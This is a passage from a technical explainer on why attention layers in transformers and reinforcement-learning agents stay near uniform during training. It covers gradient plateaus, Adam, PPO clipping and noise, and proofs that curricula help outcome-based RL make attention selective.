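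They then trained a one-layer transformer on a collection of simple stories, using initial weights of various sizes. When the initial weights were small, the attention patterns diversified over time and the network learned. When they were large, attention entropy quickly fell to nearly zero and the network failed to train effectively. Learning is slow when attention starts out diffuse, but a diffuse start seems easier to recover from than a sharp and arbitrary one.

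Giorlandino and Goldt's result about gradients goes further than the theorem of Noci and colleagues. Below the threshold, the query and key gradients (rescaled for the size of the network and the length of the sequence) vanish even if the inputs are all different. A transformer with small initial weights still learns to attend in Giorlandino and Goldt's experiment, although their result, taken literally, would rule this out. They explain the discrepancy by the residual path, which carries gradient around the attention layer to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs) from the first step. Once the embeddings change, they lose the random, nearly perpendicular arrangement that the proof depends on.

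The long-sequence limit also exaggerates the problem for short lists of inputs. The gradient in the formula depends mainly on the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/n under uniform attention over n inputs. This sum approaches zero as n grows, but it is 0.1 for an agent with ten inputs.

Depth is also unlikely to be the cause in the Atari agents described earlier, which have only one or two attention layers. Similar inputs are a more plausible cause, since an agent that observes several vehicles or units with almost the same features has a small covariance in its first layer. A residual path can't be essential for escaping uniform attention, because the Atari agents of Mott and colleagues have none around their attention and many of their heads still became selective.

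### Long plateaus and sudden selectivity

Exponential growth away from a saddle looks like a plateau followed by a jump. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, traced this in a one-layer transformer with small initial weights. It learned to predict the next token in random sequences in which one token is much more common than the others. Their analysis divides the training into stages:

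- The embeddings and the output matrix grow first and fit the overall token frequencies. The query and key matrices stay at about their initial size, because the gradient on the scores is zero when all the parameters are zero.
- The network reaches a second saddle, where the embeddings and the output matrix have settled. The query and key matrices now grow exponentially, each driving the other as in the toy example, and every token comes to attend to the most common one.
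- The stronger attention in turn changes the embeddings. The common token's embedding and those of the rarer tokens move in opposite directions, and the rarer tokens attend to the common one less.
- Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens eventually open a new direction for the embeddings, and the cycle starts again.

In the synthetic experiment, four tokens had long-run frequencies of 75, 19, 5 and 1 per cent. Attention to the most common token rose for all queries between steps 350 and 550, then fell when the query was one of the other three tokens. The same simplified network showed a similar pattern on Wikipedia text and on simple stories. The theory covers only one layer with one head, but it complicates the reading of attention maps. The early selectivity followed how common a token was, which needn't match how useful it is. And because attention became focused and then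 spread out again, a diffuse map from the middle of training could come from before or after a selective phase.

A plateau can also arise without a product of query and key matrices. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model in which each head learns a single vector and scores each input by its dot product with that vector. One input in each sequence contains a hidden signal, the rest are noise, and the network has to return the input with the signal. In one version, part of the signal is the same in every sequence and another part flips sign at random.

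The heads learn the constant part of the signal almost at once. They learn the flipping part later because, near the start, a head's losses on sequences with one sign cancel its gains on those with the other. The average gradient is therefore close to zero, even though the distinctive input may have a substantial gradient in every sequence. The heads have to diverge from each other before either can use the flipping part. In an experiment with two heads and ten inputs of 10,000 dimensions each, the heads began to align with the constant part after about 1 unit of training time and with the flipping part after about 10. The delay grows with the logarithm of the dimension. If the signal has no constant part, the heads learn nothing about it until this late phase.

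Uniform attention can also be the best solution when training data is limited, rather than a delay in learning. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token at each position, and varied the number of training sequences. Softmax attention stayed uniform up to about 300 sequences, where it jumped to attending to the previous token and the loss dropped abruptly. Physicists call this a first-order transition, because the best solution switches from one distinct state to another without passing through the states in between.

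Their explanation concerns which solution is best and makes no reference to how long training takes. To single out one position, softmax needs large differences between scores, which means larger weights, and the training penalises large weights. The benefit of copying grows with the amount of data, while the penalty doesn't. With little data, uniform attention is the better compromise, and they report that every softmax run reached the best solution. More training on 200 sequences would therefore not have made the attention selective, whereas a network on a plateau may only need more time. The amount of data required grows slightly faster than the sequence length. (Linear attention, which skips the softmax, changed more gradually. It first learned to average and then moved smoothly towards copying.)

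All these experiments are supervised, so the network always learns from the correct answer. An agent has only a noisy estimate of its gradient, which could make the same plateaus last longer.

### When the scores have a ceiling

Some attention layers can't become very selective however long they train. An ordinary dot product can grow without limit, but some designs use the cosine of the angle between query and key, which always lies between −1 and 1, and divide it by a constant called the temperature, T. (Bica and colleagues use the same form of score in their training loss, though not for attention.) One input gets the largest possible weight when its cosine is 1 and all the others are at −1:

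a_max = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2/T)).

With T = 1, the largest possible weight is 0.45 for 10 inputs and 0.07 for 100. These values require every other key to point directly away from the query. If the other keys are at right angles to the query, which is more typical in high dimensions, the largest weight is 0.23 for 10 inputs and 0.03 for 100.

The bound on the scores also sets a minimum entropy. For 100 inputs at T = 1, entropy is lowest when about a fifth of the cosines are 1 and the rest are −1, which gives a normalised value of about 0.90. A value of 0.95 from such a layer is therefore about halfway between its most selective attention and uniform attention, although it looks close to uniform. The brain-decoding networks with almost equal weights also had bounded scores, so the bound may partly explain those weights.

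Lowering the temperature T removes the restriction. For one of 100 inputs to reach a weight of 0.9, T has to be at most about 0.29 if the other inputs' scores can reach −1, and about 0.15 if they stay at zero. A network that learns its temperature can reach such a value during training, but one with a fixed temperature of 1 cannot.

### What Adam repairs

Most of the difficulties before the ceiling involve small gradients that point in a useful direction. Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers and many reinforcement-learning agents, handles these well because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. A gradient that is consistently 0.0001 therefore moves its parameter about as far per step as one that is consistently 0.1.

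This largely cancels the factor of 1/n. In the earlier example, where training adjusted the scores directly, plain gradient descent took 29 times as long to bring the distinctive input's weight to 0.5 with 100 inputs as with four. If every score moved at the same constant speed, as it roughly would under Adam, the ratio would be about 4, because a weight of 0.5 requires a score gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 with 100 inputs and ln 3 ≈ 1.1 with four.

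Noci and colleagues tested whether mismatched gradient sizes explain much of Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They trained transformers to translate German into English and measured quality with BLEU, which compares the output's overlap with reference translations. With the standard architecture, SGD reached 31.4 and Adam reached 35.4. Removing the normalisation layers and scaling down what each layer adds to the residual path raised SGD to 32.8. Also multiplying the attention scores by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients, raised it to 35.7. So on this task, a fixed correction to the scale of the gradients did about as well as Adam's adaptive one. Noci and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single, fairly small benchmark.

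Adam's rescaling can't help when the gradient has no useful direction. If the inputs are identical, the gradient is exactly zero, and dividing it by any number leaves it at zero. If contributions from different situations cancel, as with the flipping signal, Adam enlarges whatever imbalance is left in the batch, which may point the wrong way. Nor can Adam raise the limit on bounded scores or change which solution is best. In the copying task, the networks that Lavie and colleagues trained with Adam kept uniform attention when they had too few sequences. Noci and colleagues also used Adam to train deep transformers, and the deeper ones, whose representations started out more closely aligned, still had more difficulty escaping.

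## What do policy gradients and PPO add to the problem?

The gradients of uniform attention are small, and policy-gradient training also makes them noisy, because most of the variation in an action's estimated advantage may come from causes other than the action. PPO also sets some of these gradients to exactly zero.

### How reward reaches an attention score

Suppose the attention layer is in the policy. The contribution of a single step to the gradient comes about like this:

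- The agent observes a state. The layer computes its weights a_i and its output o, and the layers above turn o into a probability for each action.
- The agent samples one action, carries it out and goes on acting.
- From the rewards that follow, the algorithm computes one number for that action, the estimated advantage Â.
- Backpropagation finds u, the gradient of the sampled action's log-probability with respect to o. By the softmax derivative of the previous section, the step then pushes the score of input i by Â · a_i · u·(v_i − o).

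When Â is positive, training raises the scores of inputs whose value vectors would have made the sampled action more probable, and when Â is negative, it lowers them. The product doesn't depend on whether input i was related to the reward. That relationship affects the scores only over many samples, if Â and u·(v_i − o) have the same sign more often than not.

The average of u over the policy's own actions is zero, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and can't all rise together. So any part of Â that doesn't depend on the action averages out over many samples, but it still adds noise to each update. If an agent picks between two actions at random and both have an estimated advantage of +5, sampling one action pushes the scores one way and sampling the other pushes them back.

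The gradient also shrinks as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the expected gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the policy becomes nearly deterministic before attention becomes selective, little gradient is left to change the attention.

### Where the noise comes from

The true advantage is an average over all later states and actions, as Lehmann (2024) stresses in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but training usually samples only one continuation from each state. If an agent brakes for a pedestrian and then crashes for an unrelated reason 50 steps later, the crash counts against the braking. This is the credit assignment problem, and sparse reward makes it harder, as Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues note in *Transformers in Reinforcement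 Learning* (2023).

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the variance of a policy gradient into parts due to the sampled action, the trajectory after it, and the agent's state. In a simple test task, where a point mass moves in two dimensions for 100 steps, the action contributed much less variance than the trajectory after it.

Algorithms reduce this noise by replacing some of the later rewards with value estimates. The version that Schulman and colleagues use in PPO is

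Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ discounts later rewards and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on actual rewards. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps later enters with a weight of 0.9405¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002, against 0.37 if λ were 1. So the actor learns about distant rewards almost entirely through the critic. An error in V(s_t) only adds noise, because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. But an error in the value of a *later* state can depend on the action, and then it pushes the attention scores in a wrong direction that no amount of averaging removes.

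### A worked example

This toy problem is only an illustration and doesn't model any real agent. There are n independent inputs x_i, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the action y should match x_1. The attention output is m = Σ a_i x_i, and the policy chooses y = +1 with probability σ(wm), where σ is the logistic function and w is a single readout weight. The reward is 1 if y = x_1 and 0 otherwise. The return is this reward plus noise ε, which represents whatever happens later, has standard deviation S and is independent of everything else. A hundred later events that each contribute a variance of 1 would give S = 10. The baseline is 1/2.

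The reward minus the baseline is y·x_1/2. When w is small, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to wm is y/2. Since y² = 1, the gradient estimates from one episode are

for w: x_1m/4 + εym/2,

for the score of x_1: w·a_1·[x_1(x_1 − m)/4 + εy(x_1 − m)/2].

With uniform weights, m has a variance of 1/n and x_1 − m has a variance of 1 − 1/n. For positive w, and with S large enough that the noise outweighs the variation in the reward itself, this gives:

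| | Readout w | Score of x_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | 1/(4n) | w(1 − 1/n)/(4n) |
| Standard deviation | S/(2√n) | wS√(1 − 1/n)/(2n) |
| Signal-to-noise ratio per episode | 1/(2S√n) | √(1 − 1/n)/(2S) |
| The same for n = 16, S = 10 | 0.0125 | 0.048 |
| Episodes for a ratio of 1 | 6,400 | about 430 |

Averaging over N episodes multiplies the ratio by √N, which gives the last row. Even at a ratio of 1, the estimate has the right sign only about 84 per cent of the time.

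The score is easier to estimate than the readout w, by a factor of 15. Uniform attention dilutes x_1 with fifteen irrelevant inputs before it reaches w, whereas the score's gradient depends on how x_1 differs from the average. But that gradient is proportional to w. It is zero when w = 0, and if w starts out negative, training moves attention away from the one input that matters. So attention can't move usefully until the readout, which learns more slowly, has at least the right sign.

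The order of learning is the same even without noise. If w starts at 0 and gradient ascent adjusts w and the scores with the same learning rate, the score of x_1 exceeds the others by roughly w²/2. When w reaches 1, this gap is about 0.5 and the attention weight on x_1 has risen from 0.06 to 0.10, but the normalised entropy is still above 0.99.

Noise makes the scores wander, and with large enough steps it would create arbitrary preferences rather than hold the weights at 1/n. But noisy updates move a score much less than consistent ones. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003, 10,000 updates in a consistent direction move a score by about 3, which multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 20. If the gradient is pure noise, most of the steps cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, which changes its relative weight by about 3 per cent. A noisy gradient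 and a modest learning rate can therefore leave attention near uniform even though Adam has corrected for the gradient's small size. In a real layer each score depends on many parameters, so it could wander further.

### How noisy are the gradients in practice?

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured this for PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated walking robots. They froze a policy, estimated its gradient ten times from fresh experience, and computed the cosine similarity between the estimates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared estimates with a "true" gradient computed from millions of steps. With about 2,000 steps per estimate, a standard amount at the time, agreement was poor, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement got worse as training progressed and was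 worst on the hardest task, a humanoid. The agents still kept improving.

The critics were also inaccurate. On one walking task, the learned value function differed from the true values by about 50 per cent, although it fitted its own training targets well. Using it as a baseline still helped, as agents trained without any baseline ended up with little more than a tenth of the reward.

These numbers are a historical reference point, from networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and no attention. The variance of an estimate falls in proportion to the number of independent samples, so a system that collects a hundred times as much experience per update could have much less noisy estimates. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that steps from the same episode are related, so 2,000 steps may contain only a handful of independent episodes. They also found that late in PPO training, updates that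 increased PPO's objective often lowered the true reward, even with several orders of magnitude more samples.

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the noise exactly for some simple systems. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient estimator, which multiplies the log-probability gradients of a whole episode by its total return. Their noise-to-signal ratio is the estimator's variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For a single parameter, this ratio is the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio in the worked example, so it equals the number of episodes in the last row of the table. It can also be compared with the cosine similarities of Ilyas and colleagues, because in a large network two estimates with a noise-to-signal ratio of R have an expected similarity of about 1/(1 + R). A similarity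 of 0.1 therefore corresponds to R = 9.

Han and Yang's policies choose a continuous action from a normal distribution. In a one-step linear system, the noise-to-signal ratio grows as σ_0²/σ² when the spread of starting states, σ_0, is much larger than the spread of actions, σ. Over longer episodes, the variance stays bounded if the controlled system is stable and grows exponentially with the number of steps if it is unstable. As the policy approaches the optimum, its actions become less random, so the ratio typically rises during training and can grow without limit. In one nonlinear system, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy collapse. Using a larger batch postponed the collapse, and using the exact gradient prevented it.

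A policy that chooses between discrete actions behaves similarly. With two actions and independent noise in the return, the ratio is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so it rises 25-fold as p goes from 0.5 to 0.99. This suggests that the agent first learns what it can from the average of its inputs and becomes more confident in its actions as a result. Only then would it need the finer gradient that makes its attention selective, and by that time the gradient would be weak and noisy. This is an inference, because Han and Yang's systems have no attention layer, and neither they nor Ilyas and colleagues measured how noise is distributed over the layers of a transformer.

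Han and Yang show that in linear systems an exact baseline can stop the noise from blowing up as the actions become less random, but that any lasting error in the baseline can bring the problem back. This is a serious limitation, because Ilyas and colleagues found errors of 50 per cent.

### When is PPO's gradient exactly zero?

Over PPO's several updates on one batch, the policy drifts away from the one that collected the data. Let r be the new probability of the sampled action divided by its old probability. The clipped objective is the average over samples of

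min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â ),

where clip replaces values outside the range by the nearest limit and ε is often 0.2. Whether a sample still contributes a gradient depends on both r and the sign of Â:

| | r below 1 − ε | r within the range | r above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | full gradient | full gradient | zero |
| Negative advantage | zero | full gradient | full gradient |

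The full gradient is r·Â times the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient is zero only when Â = 0 or when the action's probability has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved too far in the wrong direction, the gradient is still nonzero and can bring it back. When the gradient is zero, it is zero for every parameter, because the sample's objective depends on the network only through r. A clipped sample therefore has no effect on the attention scores, even if changing them would have been useful.

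On the first update after each batch is collected, r is 1 for every sample, so clipping has no effect and PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can't explain a missing gradient on that update. On later updates, r can still leave the clipping range, because updates from other samples change the same parameters.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that common software for training language models rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing PPO's probability ratio r, which makes r too large on average. Updates that raise an action's probability therefore reach PPO's clipping limit early.

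### Do these parts of PPO keep attention diffuse?

Clipping might slow the training of attention if other layers change faster. The readout and the embeddings can start moving the action probabilities at once, while the attention scores start to change only after those layers have. If the faster layers alone bring r to 1.2, that sample has no gradient in the remaining passes over the batch, so it can't train the attention scores further. This is an argument from the objective, not a measured result, and the effect is probably small. Because r returns to 1 with each new batch, clipping slows attention's training without stopping it. In the worked example clipping would hardly ever apply, because m is typically about 1/4 in size, and moving an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would require w to change by 1.6 within one batch.

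PPO's clipping might matter more for rare actions. An action's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 in one batch before its gradient vanishes. If this limit held exactly, reaching 0.5 would take at least 22 batches. If noticing a particular input helps the agent only when it also takes that rare action, learning to attend to the input is delayed too.

Removing the clip isn't a solution. Schulman and colleagues compared several settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39 because of a very poor result on one task.

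An action-entropy bonus also sends a gradient through the attention weights. In the worked example we can calculate that gradient. For small w, the entropy of the two actions changes with the score of input i at an average rate of

−w²·a_i·(a_i − Σ_j a_j²)/4.

With uniform weights, a_i and Σ a_j² are both 1/n, so the bonus has no average effect on any score. Once one input has more weight than the others, the bonus pushes that input's score back down, because concentrated attention makes m larger and the actions more predictable. The bonus therefore favours diffuse attention here, but only as a side effect. With a typical coefficient of 0.01, this effect is less than 1 per cent of the reward's push on x_1 for any w up to 1.

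The bonus can also have the opposite effect. It keeps the action probabilities away from 0 and 1, which keeps the factor p(1 − p) that scales any gradient reaching attention from approaching zero. Han and Yang make a related point about their continuous policies, where an entropy bonus leaves the best policy somewhat random and so keeps the noise-to-signal ratio finite.

The work cited here measures effects on *action* entropy, not attention entropy, and mostly in language models. Petrenko and colleagues find that policy gradients lower action entropy when the actions with high advantages are already the probable ones, and that PPO's repeated updates on the same data amplify the fall. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by analysing random rewards, which contain nothing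 to learn. The upper limit, which stops increases in probability, lowers action entropy, and the lower limit, which stops decreases, raises it. Changing the two limits also controlled entropy in training on mathematical problems with real rewards. But they attribute the direction of these effects to the way pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few words, so the result may not carry over to a new agent that starts out choosing almost evenly among five actions.

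A critic that shares the attention layer is the more plausible cause of trouble. In that case PPO maximises a sum,

clipped objective − c_1·(V − target)² + c_2·(action entropy),

and the attention scores follow the combined gradient. PPO implementations often rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, but they don't always rescale the returns that the critic has to predict. If someone multiplies every reward by 100, the rescaled advantages stay the same, while the critic's initial errors and its gradient on the shared scores become about 100 times as large. Adam doesn't restore the balance, because it divides the combined gradient by its overall size and the policy's share shrinks with it. The critic also goes on training the scores on samples for which clipping has removed the policy's gradient.

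Whether this makes attention more diffuse depends on which inputs are needed to predict value. In the rover game, predicting value required attention to one tower, and a critic like that would help a policy that shared its attention layer. In the worked example, the expected return at the start is 1/2 whatever the inputs are, because the agent acts at random. When the attention weights are uniform, a critic sharing that layer does not push the scores in any direction on average and only adds noise from the returns. The imbalance follows from the loss function, but its effect on attention in trained PPO agents is only inferred here. Rescaling the rewards, as Ilyas and colleagues did in their PPO runs, reduces the imbalance.

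### Why early transformers failed as agents

In 2019, standard transformers often learned nothing when researchers trained them from reward alone. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that used a transformer as memory, so that the attention ran over past time steps. Transformers that attended over the units in a single StarCraft observation had already worked. The memory agents had 12 layers and played 30 tasks in a 3D environment. A random policy scores 0 and a human scores 100:

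| Network | Mean score | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 99.3 | 9.25 |
| Standard transformer with memory | 5.0 | 28.6 |
| Layer normalisation moved off the residual path | 107.0 | 28.6 |
| The same, with gates (GTrXL) | 117.6 | 66.4 |
| A narrower GTrXL | 111.5 | 22.4 |

Most of the improvement came from moving layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. In the standard design it comes after each addition to the residual path, so the current observation passes through 24 such operations before it reaches the policy. Parisotto and colleagues moved it to the inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which leaves a path from observation to action that is free of normalisation. They hypothesise that the agent can then first learn to react to what it sees and later learn to use its memory, since remembering where it has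 walked is useful only once it can walk.

Numerical breakdown doesn't explain the standard transformer's failure, because its loss never diverged across 25 settings on a maze task. The loss of the reordered version without gates diverged in 16 per cent of runs, and adding gates reduced this to zero.

GTrXL replaces each addition on the residual path with a gate. If x is the vector on the path and y is the output from attention, the gate outputs (1 − z)x + zh, where h is computed from x and y, and z lies between 0 and 1. Parisotto and colleagues subtract a bias of 2 inside the gate, so if its other terms start near zero, z starts at σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 and the gate is nearly closed. On the maze, four-layer networks with this bias learned considerably faster than those with a bias of zero.

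A nearly closed gate also reduces the gradient that reaches attention. Along the direct path alone, the gradient to an attention block's output is multiplied by 0.12 at its own gate and by 0.88 at each gate above it. In a four-layer network with eight gates, the resulting factor is about 0.10 for the top attention block and 0.05 for the bottom one, compared with 1 for plain addition. Adam can make up for much of this, as it can for other constant factors. But attention still has little influence on early actions, so the reward provides little information about which inputs to weight.

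The agents with nearly closed gates learned faster, but this doesn't show that small attention gradients are harmless, because a gate with a bias of zero starts half open and also halves what passes along the residual path. With that bias, the same calculation gives the bottom attention block a factor of only 0.004 and the top one 0.25. The bias of 2 therefore increases the direct gradient to the lowest layer. The evidence also consists of scores and learning curves, which can't show whether the failed transformers' attention was diffuse. Parisotto and colleagues trained with V-MPO, which uses advantages to build a target policy and moves towards it, so their results don't isolate anything specific to PPO.

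Transformers are no longer unusual in reinforcement learning. Petrenko and colleagues describe policy gradients as the standard way to improve language models' reasoning. But pretraining has already given these models a working readout, so they skip the stage at which the worked example gets stuck.

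## When does policy-gradient training provably make attention selective?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proved that policy gradients can make attention selective in transformers simple enough to analyse. Most of these networks start with a working readout, as a pretrained language model does, so the remaining question is whether the attention layer can learn which input to look up from reward alone. That depends mainly on how often the untrained network receives a reward *because* it used the right inputs. Such rewards are very rare when a task takes many steps and only the final answer is rewarded.

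### Short tasks and long tasks

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. The task starts from one of d possible states. The prompt lists L transitions, each of which turns any state into another, and the network has to apply them in order, writing down the state after each step. It gets a reward of 1 if the last state is right and 0 otherwise. Each transition and each step of the answer has a position label. A fixed rule pairs the two sets of labels, and the attention layer has to learn that rule.

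The transformer has one attention head, and a single matrix Q replaces the separate query and key matrices. The layer adds the attention output to the current state and passes the result to a feed-forward network, which can already apply a single transition to a state. Training changes only Q, which starts at zero, so every transition begins with an attention weight of 1/L.

Huang and colleagues prove two results about training with the exact policy gradient:

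- If L is at most a constant C_B, the weight on the correct transition rises to at least 1 − ε at every step, and the reward approaches 1. The number of updates needed is polynomial in d.
- If L is more than 2C_B, then for as long as all the scores stay near zero, the success rate stays at about 1/d, the same as guessing. The gradient on each score is at most of order d^(−Ω(L)), so it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

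C_B describes how strongly the feed-forward network responds to a transition. The paper's definitions imply that if a transition has weight a, the state it leads to gets an unnormalised probability of d^(C_B·a), while a state that no listed transition leads to gets about 1. Suppose d = 1,000 and C_B = 6. With three equally weighted transitions, each outcome gets 1,000² = 1,000,000, so the 997 unrelated states have almost none of the total probability. The network therefore applies the right transition a third of the time, and gets all three steps right in one attempt out of 27. With 18 transitions, each outcome gets only 10, and the 982 unrelated states together have most of the probability. The network then takes the right step with probability 0.009, and gets all 18 steps right with probability about 10⁻³⁷.

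### Why the gradient is flat

The network with 18 transitions still earns a reward about once in a thousand attempts, but only by luck. Because the transitions form a mathematical group, a single completely random step makes every final state equally likely, however well the network chose the other steps. A reward after such an attempt therefore carries no information about where attention should go.

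Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. If we ignore the wrong transitions in the list, each step behaves as though the network applied the correct transition with probability Δ and a random one otherwise. The expected reward is then

J = 1/d + (1 − 1/d)·Δ^L.

Huang and colleagues prove that once attention clearly favours the correct transition over the others in the list, the gradient that raises that transition's score is proportional to Δ^L·(1 − Δ). Δ^L is the probability that none of the steps was random, and 1 − Δ shrinks as the network becomes certain. They bound the gradient near uniform attention separately.

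They also analysed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the network the correct state after every step. With SFT, the same network, starting from the same uniform weights, learns to attend correctly for L far beyond C_B, up to any fixed power of log d. So uniform attention alone does not prevent learning here. It makes each step unreliable, and that unreliability compounds over all L steps when the reward depends only on the final answer.

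### How easier problems help

All problem lengths use the same pairing of labels, and therefore the same matrix Q, so what the network learns from short problems also helps it with long ones. Here are the values of Δ^L·(1 − Δ) for three lengths:

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

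At Δ = 0.5, only the five-step problems provide a useful gradient. By the time they have raised Δ to 0.9, the 15-step problems contribute about a third as much as the five-step ones, and at 0.99 even the 45-step problems do their share. (The table is slightly too favourable to the long problems. For a given Q, Δ is lower when more transitions compete for the weight.)

If the lengths are far apart, the network solves the short problems almost perfectly before the long ones provide any gradient. The factor 1 − Δ is then close to zero, and training nearly stops. Huang and colleagues prove this for mixtures in which each length is R times the previous one. They measure the training time between reaching 99 per cent reward on one length and 1 per cent on the next. When R grows with d, this wait is of order d^(C_B − 1) times the longest length, divided by the learning rate. When R is a constant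 of at least 2, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least about d^(C_B²/(C_B + R)), which is d⁴ if C_B = 6 and R = 3.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 96 states and sampled batches of 512 problems. Training on five-step problems alone gave nearly perfect reward and concentrated attention, but with only 15-step or only 45-step problems, both reward and attention stalled. With a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the network progressed from one length to the next, but with a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout. The transitions in this experiment commute, so their order doesn't affect the result. The theory excludes this case because a network could then get the right answer by attending in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to be mild at these lengths.

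Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models to multiply using GRPO, which clips its updates as PPO does. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exceeded 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when it was trained only on five-digit numbers. Models trained on a mixture of closely spaced lengths learned the harder problems one after another, but when the lengths were widely spaced, accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero. They report only accuracy for these models, so the runs can't show that attention caused the plateaus.

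### Does the training data have to include easy cases?

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a different task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They give the network the edges of two separate chains, each with n vertices, and a starting vertex on one of them. The network writes one vertex at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that chain is the one it started on. To earn the reward reliably, it has to look up, at every step, the edge that leads out of the current vertex.

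They use a single-layer transformer with linear attention (no softmax), so its attention coefficients don't sum to 1. They train the attention matrix by gradient flow (gradient ascent in infinitely small steps) with exact gradients, and keep the value matrix fixed. There are two main results:

- Suppose a fixed share c of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end of a chain. Then, after training for a time of order n²/(cε²), the network moves forward along the chain with a probability of at least 1 − ε at every step, including on longer problems than it trained on. (The proof also excludes training problems of intermediate difficulty, which Ran-Milo and colleagues believe is unnecessary.)
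- Suppose that every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Then the network's behaviour stays within ε of where it began until a time of order ε²·e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant.

The second result has a cause much like the random step in the previous task. Once the network jumps to a distant vertex, symmetry makes it equally likely to finish on either chain. From a distant start, an untrained network almost certainly makes such a jump, so the reward is close to a coin flip whatever the attention layer does at the other steps.

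The theorem requires the untrained network to prefer moving forwards to moving backwards by a margin that doesn't shrink as the chains get longer, which rules out starting from uniform attention. If all the attention coefficients were equal, the network would choose the next vertex with a probability of only about 1/(2n). The theorem therefore shows that reward can strengthen an existing preference, but not that it can create one. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained both matrices from small random values using sampled gradients, and the main pattern persisted.

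They also fine-tuned a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model on systems of equations, rewarding a correct final answer in the required format, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9 per cent accuracy. Training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2 per cent, and a mixture that stopped at 10 gave 91.6 per cent. Including easy problems also helped in an ablation that held fixed the variety of the problems and the share of the hardest ones. A model trained only on very easy problems did not generalise to the hard ones.

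### How many samples does a curriculum save?

The results so far describe gradients averaged over every possible attempt. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, instead count how many samples training needs. One of their tasks is sparse parity, in which the network must determine whether the number of ones at k secret positions in a d-bit input is odd or even. Attention selects one position at a time, and a fixed feed-forward network combines the bit there with the running result. Training changes only one block of the attention layer's combined query-key matrix. Before training, the model is equally likely to select any position the rules allow.

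If the network picks even one wrong position, its answer is right half the time, so picking the correct first position helps only when all the later choices are correct too. That is so unlikely that the gradient for the correct first choice differs from the others by only about d^(−(k+1)). Detecting a difference that small takes about d^(2k+2) samples, the inverse of its square.

A curriculum makes the difference much larger. In one version, training begins with a one-position problem and adds a position at each stage. In another, the network starts from a partial solution that covers less and less of the problem. At each stage the correct choice stands out by about 1/d, so about d² samples per stage are enough, or (k+1)d² in total. For d = 8 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 17 million samples without a curriculum and 256 with one.

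In their experiment of that size, training with the curricula converged with 76 samples, while direct training took 1,600,076. The curricula concentrated attention on the correct sequence of positions, whereas direct training left substantial weight on wrong positions.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ordering problems by difficulty. In Bu and colleagues' theorem, direct training takes only one large gradient step, while each curriculum takes k + 1 steps. The curricula also need extra information, either the right answer to each shortened problem or a correct partial solution. Providing that information is closer to supervising individual steps than to mixing easy problems into the training data.

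### Learning the readout as well

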